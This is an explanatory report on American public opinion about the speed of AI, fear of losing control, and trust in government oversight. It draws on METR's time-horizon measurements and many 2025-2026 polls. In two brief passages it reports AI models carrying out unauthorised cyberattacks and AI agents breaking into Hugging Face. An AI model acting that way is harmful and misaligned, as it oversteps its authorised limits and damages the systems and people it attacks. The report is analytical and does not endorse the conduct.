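# Public trust in government oversight of AI, and the danger of an unmonitored AI race

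## What do trust, oversight and an AI race mean?

Public trust in government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people believe that public authorities can monitor the companies that build AI, and would do so competently and honestly. Survey organisations have asked versions of this question in dozens of countries, and Americans are among the most doubtful. AI companies compete with one another, governments compete through them, and a developer in a hurry may skimp on safety in ways that nobody outside the company can see. Judging whether people are right to doubt their governments requires distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse.

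### Frontier AI and its speed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or work through a research problem without anyone redesigning it for the job. The main American developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, which some sources call SpaceXAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build competing models. All these companies depend on compute, the chips and computing operations that train and run models.

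Two years ago most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Frontier models now solve multistep problems on their own and write code for the companies that built them, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The most quoted measure of this change is the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, which calls it the "time horizon". Philanthropies supply most of METR's money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

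METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of computer tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

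A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works alone. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

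*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives round figures for the length of tasks AI models could manage. The model behind the first ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reached 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon grows less than fourfold at a doubling time of 196 days and about seventeenfold at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows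 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats a figure of four months from MIT Technology Review. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, the horizon grows roughly elevenfold in the meantime at the seven-month pace and 64-fold at the four-month pace.

The individual horizon estimates are much less reliable than the trend. Lee points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. That suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR (2026) disclosed that correcting one modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

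Two outside reanalyses reach similar conclusions. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

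The benchmark also covers a narrow range of work, since nearly all its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is no measure of reliability and that success at coding does not prove general intelligence. Data from inside the companies partly support him. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizon for 80% success on the companies' own research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own upward adjustment) and 9 minutes at Google. On the benchmark, the 80% horizon had reached about four hours in early 2026.

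Even so, AI is getting better at messier work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. The public impression that AI is improving quickly therefore has a sound basis, at least for work that a computer can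 check, but how far this applies to other work is still disputed.

### Oversight: seeing, judging, correcting

Oversight is the power of a public body to see what developers do, judge it and correct it. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design and flight-test results of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA compares them with published safety standards and refuses to certify an aircraft that falls short. It can still order repairs or ground the whole fleet years later.

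Any one of these powers can fail even when the others are in place. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had standards and the authority to refuse approval, but it lacked information it needed to properly judge a flight-control system that played a part in both crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about that system.

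Monitoring is the part of oversight that gathers information, through reports, audits and inspections. When one state monitors another to check that it is keeping an agreement, this is usually called verification. Another part of oversight is the power to act on what a government learns about AI developers, for example by banning a model. A government with only one of these parts has incomplete oversight.

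AI is harder to judge than aircraft. Engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, but nobody has comparable tests for a model that may outgrow a task suite within months of its release. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

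### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's belief that an institution will do a given task competently and honestly. An institution is trustworthy if it would actually do so.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she says that trustworthiness matters more because trust is only a response to it, and that the difficulty is placing and refusing trust well. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British Parliament, she called three common claims misconceived: that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. Her distinction gives four combinations, since an institution may or may not be trustworthy, and people may or may not trust it.

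| | The institution would do the task well | The institution would do it badly |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust |
| **People distrust it** | Misplaced distrust | Well-placed distrust |

Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX in 2018 because the FAA had certified it misplaced their trust. Such trust is comfortable until something goes wrong, and it removes the pressure to fix a weak regulator.

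Misplaced distrust is easier to overlook. An AI inspectorate might find dangerous faults and get developers to repair them, but have to keep its findings confidential. People would see no results and might reasonably conclude that it does nothing. Legislators could then cut its budget, and developers could defy it more easily. In the bottom right corner, where people doubt an agency that is in fact weak, their doubt is useful information, and a publicity campaign that removed it would leave the public worse off.

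A survey can show which row of the table people are in, but not which column, because respondents rarely know what a regulator is able to inspect. Identifying the column requires looking at the regulator's laws, staff and access. Trust also depends on the task, so the same person may trust a government to certify aircraft and distrust it on AI without being inconsistent.

### Races, and what "unmonitored" means

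An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain by reaching a capability first, and so have reason to spend less on safety. Companies compete for customers, investment and talented staff. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores on METR's chart. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military advantage. AP writes that President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that might hinder it.

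Ordinary competition does not necessarily have this effect, since a company whose product fails in public loses customers. The danger is greatest where being first pays very well and outsiders bear most of the harm. Game theorists have modelled this situation formally. People who oppose slowing down reasonably point out that a developer or country that slows alone may fall behind a rival that takes less care. The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in 2026 for all frontier developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

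A race is unmonitored when nobody outside the developer can tell what it is building or how safely. Few real races are completely unmonitored. From August to October 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR access to its staff, data on training and compute, and results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Three of the models it examined had finished training between July and October, and none was available to the public.

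METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings and used it. Anthropic says in the report that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive for a company with competitors, but it shows how a race produces secrecy even when a developer has chosen to let outsiders in. METR saw a good deal, though both it and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. As a private nonprofit, METR has no authority to correct anything, and everyone else has to take its word for what the unpublished evidence showed.

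### How to read a poll

Much of the evidence on trust comes from polls, whose reliability depends on their samples. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so a thousand of them can represent a country. In an opt-in poll, people choose to take part, and they may not resemble the population. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* treats a missing margin of error as a red flag.

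The margin of error is the range within which the true answer probably falls, or the pollster's "wiggle room", as Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, put it. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, that comes to about 3 percentage points either way. Comparisons are less precise:

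- The gap between two answers in the same poll can have about twice the margin of a single answer.
- A change between two separate polls of 1,000 people needs to exceed roughly 4 points before it means much.
- A subgroup of about 160 people carries a margin of 8 points on one answer and 16 on the gap between two, by the reckoning of the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation.

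By this standard, we can safely say that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, since 64% said so in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll. A two-point shift in the next poll would not show that opinion had changed.

The margin-of-error formula covers only chance differences between random samples. It leaves out errors from people whom pollsters cannot reach and questions that respondents misunderstand. Courtney Kennedy of Pew called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" for this reason in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). A study of 4,221 late-campaign polls put the real margin at 6 to 7 points, about double the usual claim, according to Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error*. Pollsters can check election polls against the vote, but they have no such check for polls on AI regulation.

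Measured trust depends on how the question is worded. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in Stanford HAI's yearly compilation of AI data, describes one survey question as asking whether people trust their own government to regulate AI "responsibly", and another, from Pew, as asking about trust to regulate it "effectively". The United States came last on the first question, at 31% against a global average of 54%. A person who thinks officials are honest but not competent could answer yes to the first and no to the second. The answer options also affect the results. When Americans could say that they were unsure about federal AI regulation, about a third did so, and the 41% who expected it not to go far enough were the largest group but not a majority.

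It also helps to know who paid for a poll, because a company or campaign group that commissions one can pick the questions and publish only the answers it likes. The full questionnaire is worth finding, as is a second poll from a sponsor with different interests. Compilations need checking against the original survey. Stanford HAI, for example, gives Singapore's trust in its own government as 81% in the text and 91% in the description of the chart beside it.

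## How worried are people about the speed of AI, and would they give up a lead to slow it?

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pollsters using different methods got close to that figure throughout 2026, which makes it one of the firmer findings about public opinion on AI. It is much less clear what people would give up to slow AI down. Large majorities put safety ahead of speed when a question names no definite downside to doing so. In a September poll that mentioned the possibility of falling behind other countries, just under half supported holding back.

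### Concern about the pace

The AP-NORC Center, run by AP and a research institute at the University of Chicago, has one of the better samples. From 24 to 28 September 2026, it interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that the institute recruits at random. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

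Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same level of worry with a different set of answers. In that poll, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said about the right pace and 2% said "too slowly". The remaining 16% said they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. If the worried answer were mostly a guess by people with no real opinion, it should have been less common in the Pew poll, which let them say they were not sure. It was almost as common, and the other answers were less common. Because the polls were months apart, this is only weak evidence that the worry mostly reflects real opinions.

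An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, the figure was 65% (YouGov, 2026). Chance alone would not usually produce a six-point drop between two random samples of 1,000 people. But YouGov's polls are opt-in, so that comparison is only a rough guide, and the drop is not enough to conclude that Americans became less worried in the second half of May.

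Democrats worry more than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies by poll. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too quickly". In YouGov's poll four months earlier, the gap was only 5 points (71% and 66%), and independents were the least worried at 59%. The pollsters' methods may explain part of the difference between the polls. Politics may explain another part, since President Trump spent September arguing against a slowdown, and voters often adjust their views to match those of a leader they support. Even so, more than half of Republicans disagreed with him about the pace.

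The polls conflict on age. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 91% of baby boomers favoured slower AI development in May 2025, against 63% of millennials and 74% of Gen Z, the youngest adults. A year later, YouGov still found adults under 45 a little more relaxed, with 28% calling the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people. AP-NORC found the reverse in September 2026, when people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The conflict may reflect a real change in opinion among the young. Gallup (2026), in an annual survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

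Wider use of AI has not reassured people so far. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. This happened even though regular users are markedly less negative about AI than other people, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* shows. A slight majority in the Quinnipiac poll said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Anyone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and again in 2026 has seen directly how much AI has changed, so the concern has some source other than headlines, though this experience does not make the public a good judge of what happens inside a laboratory.

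All these polls were of Americans, and opinion in other countries may differ a good deal. The United States came last in Stanford HAI's comparison of trust in national governments to regulate AI responsibly, so Americans may be unusual on related questions too.

### Fear of losing control

People can worry about the speed of AI without fearing a catastrophe. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Pollsters have therefore asked separately about AI escaping human control.

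The most detailed figures come from a second Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. A quarter had little or no concern. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Human misuse came first by 52% to 33%, so a government that monitored only for rogue AI would neglect the danger that most people fear more.

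The news outlet Politico had commissioned a similar poll two weeks earlier, for which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's headline figure that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The 63% is the sum of these three groups, the largest of which chose "moderate". The share who saw at least a significant risk was 37%, which is a minority, but a startling one for a question about human extinction.

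Public First and Quinnipiac both conducted their polls soon after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and AI agents were reported to have broken into the company Hugging Face. This news probably raised the numbers, but it cannot have created the fear, because a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 had already found that 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens the future of civilisation, while 22% disagreed (PJ Media, *61% of Americans Say AI Threatens Humanity as Enthusiasts Push Ahead*, 2023). The polls' questions differ too much for the change from 61% to 63% to show a trend.

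The partisan gap in fear of AI seems to have reversed. In 2023, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the Politico poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 61% on the right and 72% on the left rated the risk of destruction as moderate or higher. Differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain a reversal that large. Republican voters may have partly followed a president who treats AI as a contest that America must win.

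About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on either.

### Safety before the lead

Quinnipiac's September poll is also the fullest source on what Americans would trade for safety. It interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to a Korean news report, 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do:

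- 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety.
- 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose.
- 14% wanted them to keep to the current pace.
- 5% wanted them to speed up.

The last two figures come from the Egyptian news site El Balad, which also reports two answers that appear to conflict: 81% ranked safety above staying ahead in the innovation race, but 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI.

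Many people must have given both answers. The two shares add up to 150% of the sample, and nobody counts more than once in either, so the overlap is at least

81% + 69% − 100% = 50%.

Sampling error could move that minimum by a few points. The same calculation for the 77% who wanted to stop or slow down AI gives at least 46% of respondents who held that view and also called competition with China important. So roughly half the country wants to stop or slow AI and still compete with China.

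These people's answers don't necessarily conflict. People can call any number of things important without ranking them, but they have to rank them when a question uses the words "ahead of." A sports fan can want her team to win and also want strict doping tests. Those wishes conflict only if the tests would make her team lose, and they conflict less if the other team must take the tests too. Quinnipiac's respondents may have thought that safety checks would take little time, or that a country whose AI systems misbehave isn't really winning.

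Some Americans may also doubt that the United States has a lead to give up. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% named the United States. Another 18% thought the two countries were about equal, and a third were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States was ahead, but only 17% of them did.

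This pessimism dates back to at least 2025, when Gallup found that just 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares that with the nearly half who thought in 1965 that America was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is loose because the 1965 figure is about who was ahead at the time, while the 2025 figure is a forecast.

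People who believe that China is ahead might conclude that America must not slow down, or that they are being asked to accept risks for a race already lost. In the Annenberg survey, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China was 38 points higher than the share who expected a positive one. Those who expected a negative effect may have meant that China will gain more from AI, or that AI will make the rivalry more dangerous. In either case, they do not assume that more AI makes America stronger against China.

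In Pew's survey, fewer than half of respondents (43%) called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too important or not at all important. Quinnipiac's figure for competing with China is much higher, at 69%, but Quinnipiac usually counts "somewhat important" in its totals. Pew's figure rises to 77% when those answers are included, so most of the apparent conflict probably comes from which answers each pollster counts. AP-NORC, which counted only "extremely" and "very", found that slightly under half gave high priority to competing with China, compared with 8 in 10 for human control.

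Older people and Republicans care more about leading in AI. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over call it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Among Republicans the figure is 54%, compared with 34% among Democrats.

### How the question moves the answer

Poll support for slowing down AI can range from a bare plurality to 8 in 10, depending on what alternative the question offers.

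Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025 and gives the full wording of the question. The company told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 67% were in favour. The question doesn't mention rival countries, any benefits lost by pausing, or that other experts disagree.

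In 2025, Gallup asked about a mild trade-off between rules and speed. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for keeping rules was high among both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%). Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen America's position against China and had no obvious reason to want this answer. The result is therefore more persuasive than similar ones from safety campaigners, such as a 2024 advocacy poll, reported by TIME, in which 75% of voters in both parties preferred a careful approach to being first. But "maintain rules" is vague, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so someone who wants her bank details kept safe could agree without wanting anything done about frontier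 AI.

Mentioning China doesn't necessarily change people's answers much by itself. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which registered voters chose between a careful approach and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. But the options didn't say that a careful approach would mean losing the lead, and few people will say they oppose being careful.

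The Politico poll also raised the possibility that slowing down could mean falling behind. With that wording, 48% supported holding back, 31% supported carrying on and 22% did not know. Holding back led by 17 points overall, though Politico called Americans "split". It led by 30 points on the left (58% to 28%), but its lead on the right (44% to 40%) was too small to distinguish from a tie. The share who did not know was higher overall than on either political side (16% and 13%), so people who had voted for neither must have been especially unsure.

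| Pollster and date | What people chose between | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause, no rival mentioned | 67% | 16% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety rules even if slower, or fastest development with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
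| Politico, September 2026 | Holding back and perhaps falling behind, or carrying on | 48% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing, keeping the pace or speeding up | 77% | 19% |

Although the polls were less than two weeks apart, the 29-point gap between Quinnipiac's 77% and Politico's 48% can't be attributed solely to concern about falling behind China, because the questions differed in other ways. Quinnipiac offered two cautious options, one of them moderate, and tied both to evaluating safety. The Blaze describes Politico's question as asking about a pause, while Politico's own summary describes a slowdown, and people may not regard the two as the same. To isolate the effect of China, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half.

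Campaigners on both sides have polled voters about competing with China on AI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports on a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The poll tested five wordings of the argument that America should build superintelligent AI before China does, and a majority rejected each one. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, whose labels for voters ("New Majority" and "Left Minority") show that it favours the first group, found that opinion on rapid AI development shifted once people had considered China becoming the world leader. About 43% of voters in each group thought Chinese leadership a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home. Each organisation's results suited its position, but both sets of results may be accurate for the questions asked.

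In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, required safeguards beat both no regulation and an outright ban whenever voters chose between two positions. But the wording favoured safeguards. That option was described as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option put all the responsibility on users. Hardly anyone would defend no regulation in those terms. A sceptic of regulation might instead have proposed relying on existing law and companies' fear of lawsuits, and that option would probably have lost by less.

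People who oppose slowing AI can fairly object that most of these questions let respondents favor safety without giving anything up. Losing a military or economic lead to China could do the country great harm, and a survey can't make people feel that loss in advance. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. If they are right, a slowdown would bind only the United States. The Politico result suggests that support for caution weakens when people are reminded of this.

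The complaint has limits, because even there only 31% wanted to carry on. The China argument was also unpopular when weighed against harms that were local and easy to picture. A June 2026 poll for the news service The Center Square, which Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) describes, asked about data centres, the buildings full of chips that AI runs on. In that poll, 54% said that more of them were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said that they were important for national security and competing with China. The public would probably accept some loss of speed for safety, but these polls don't show how large a loss, or whether it would accept one if China kept going at full pace.

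### Does any of this decide votes?

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters call AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but this does not measure whether they would change their vote over it. Asking about candidates gets a little closer. About 7 in 10 people in Quinnipiac's September poll would prefer a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI to one who wanted to press ahead, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). In a real election, though, voters may also weigh a candidate's party and positions on other issues, such as taxes.

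The congressional elections of November 2026 were a better test. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" one. The combined figure of 56% was widely cited. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* applies it to "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC and CBS have long shared exit polls, so the CBS figure may rest on the same interviews and should not count as independent confirmation.

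Those phrases describe different worries. Someone who objects to a data centre's noise or its effect on the electricity bill may have no view on whether AI could escape human control, and someone frightened by frontier AI may live far from any construction site. Both could truthfully answer "major" to a question that joins the two worries, so the 56% doesn't show how many people hold each one. However, CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good mostly oppose data centres near them, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. So the vote probably reflected some general unease about AI as well as local grievances.

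Voters can also call several issues a major factor, and AI came lower when pollsters ranked them. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters' top concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The limited effect of this opposition on votes is clearest among Republicans. Most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, CBS reports, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though the party's president backed the industry.

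Voters were much less forgiving when they voted directly on data centres. CNBC and the election site Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on restricting them in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry on all but one. Other trackers got different totals, and some of the measures were only advisory. Still, the votes had consequences for jobs and tax revenue, which makes them stronger evidence than poll answers. Opposition had also been growing. Quinnipiac found 65% of Americans against a new data centre in their community in March 2026 and 72% in September, and NBC's exit poll put the figure at 76% of voters.

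Interest groups quickly claimed the result. An exit poll by Hart Research, commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wanted the issue to matter, and the party's advantage on it does not show how many votes it won. The figures came out on 25 November but describe voters at the election, so they cannot show whether opinion has changed since.

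Stopping a data centre may not slow AI by much either. Analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expected some projects to move to other states. Voters who want the technology itself slowed need a legislature to act, but in AP-NORC's September poll 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% thought Democrats would handle it better and 21% thought Republicans would.

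## How far do people trust government to oversee AI?

Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government will regulate AI effectively. Trust is often higher elsewhere. In more than half of the 25 countries the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, most people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Both findings depend a good deal on the wording of the question. The main polls cover regulation of AI use in general, so they only indirectly measure whether people trust a government to oversee the companies that build frontier models.

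### How Democrats and Republicans changed places

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults on how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. Only 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Another 20% had "some", 41% had "not too much" and 26% had "none", while 7% were not sure. The widely quoted figure of 67% combines "not too much" and "none". It leaves out the people who answered "some", which also suggests limited confidence.

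When Pew asked the same question in August 2024, the figure was 62%. The 5-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 1.6 points for each survey and about 2.3 points for the change between them. The entire rise was in the answer "none", which went from 21% to 26%, while "not too much" stayed at 41%.

Confidence changed differently in each party, so the five-point rise over 18 months doesn't reflect a slow loss of confidence among Americans in general. The table gives the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The data come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

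| | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans became less doubtful about the government and Democrats became much more so. Republicans made up 45% of the 2026 sample and Democrats 49%, so their combined effect on the total was roughly

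0.45 × (−9) + 0.49 × 20 ≈ −4 + 10 = 6 points,

which is close to the actual rise of 5. Had Democrats' doubts grown by 8 points instead of 20, the total would barely have changed, and anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that nothing had happened.

Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly in early 2026, a share largely unchanged since 2023. Such stable results need careful reading because the presidency changed hands during that period, and two groups of voters could easily have moved in opposite directions without changing the total.

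Republicans probably became the more trusting party between August 2024 and March 2025, the period in which Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. In another Pew survey, from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The question was different, so these percentages are not comparable with those in the table, but a change of wording is less likely to reverse which party is more trusting. In 2026, 61% of Republicans still doubted the government, even with their own party in the White House.

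### Why American polls give different figures

Other polls put Americans' trust at 44% or 31%, and one found that two-thirds expect government policy to fail. They asked different things.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI "effectively" | 67% had little or none | Belief in the government's competence |
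| Pew, March 2025 | Trust in the US to regulate the use of AI "effectively" | 44% trusted it, 47% did not | Belief in the country's competence |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | Trust in one's own government to regulate AI "responsibly" | 31% trusted it | Belief in the government's care and good faith |
| Fox News, early 2026 | Confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate" AI | 63% lacked it | Belief in the government's competence |
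| CBS News/YouGov, May 2026 | Whether government policy will make sure that AI is used appropriately | Two-thirds said it certainly or probably would not | A prediction of what policy will achieve |

The gap between Pew's two surveys is the most puzzling, because both drew on the same panel of randomly recruited Americans. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that 44% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in March 2025. In the other series, counting "some" as trust gives 29% in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026. If all three figures measured the same thing, trust would have risen by 15 points in seven months and then fallen by 19 in eleven.

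The wording is a more likely explanation. The 2025 question asked about the country, while the 2026 question asked about its government, and many people who are proud of America have a low opinion of its government. The 2025 survey also asked about China, which only 13% of Americans trusted to regulate AI, and the comparison may have made the United States look better. The answer options differed too, and people often choose an answer partly by its position on the scale. In 2026, "some" was the middle of five options, with two above it that expressed more trust. In 2025, the only option that expressed more trust was "a lot".

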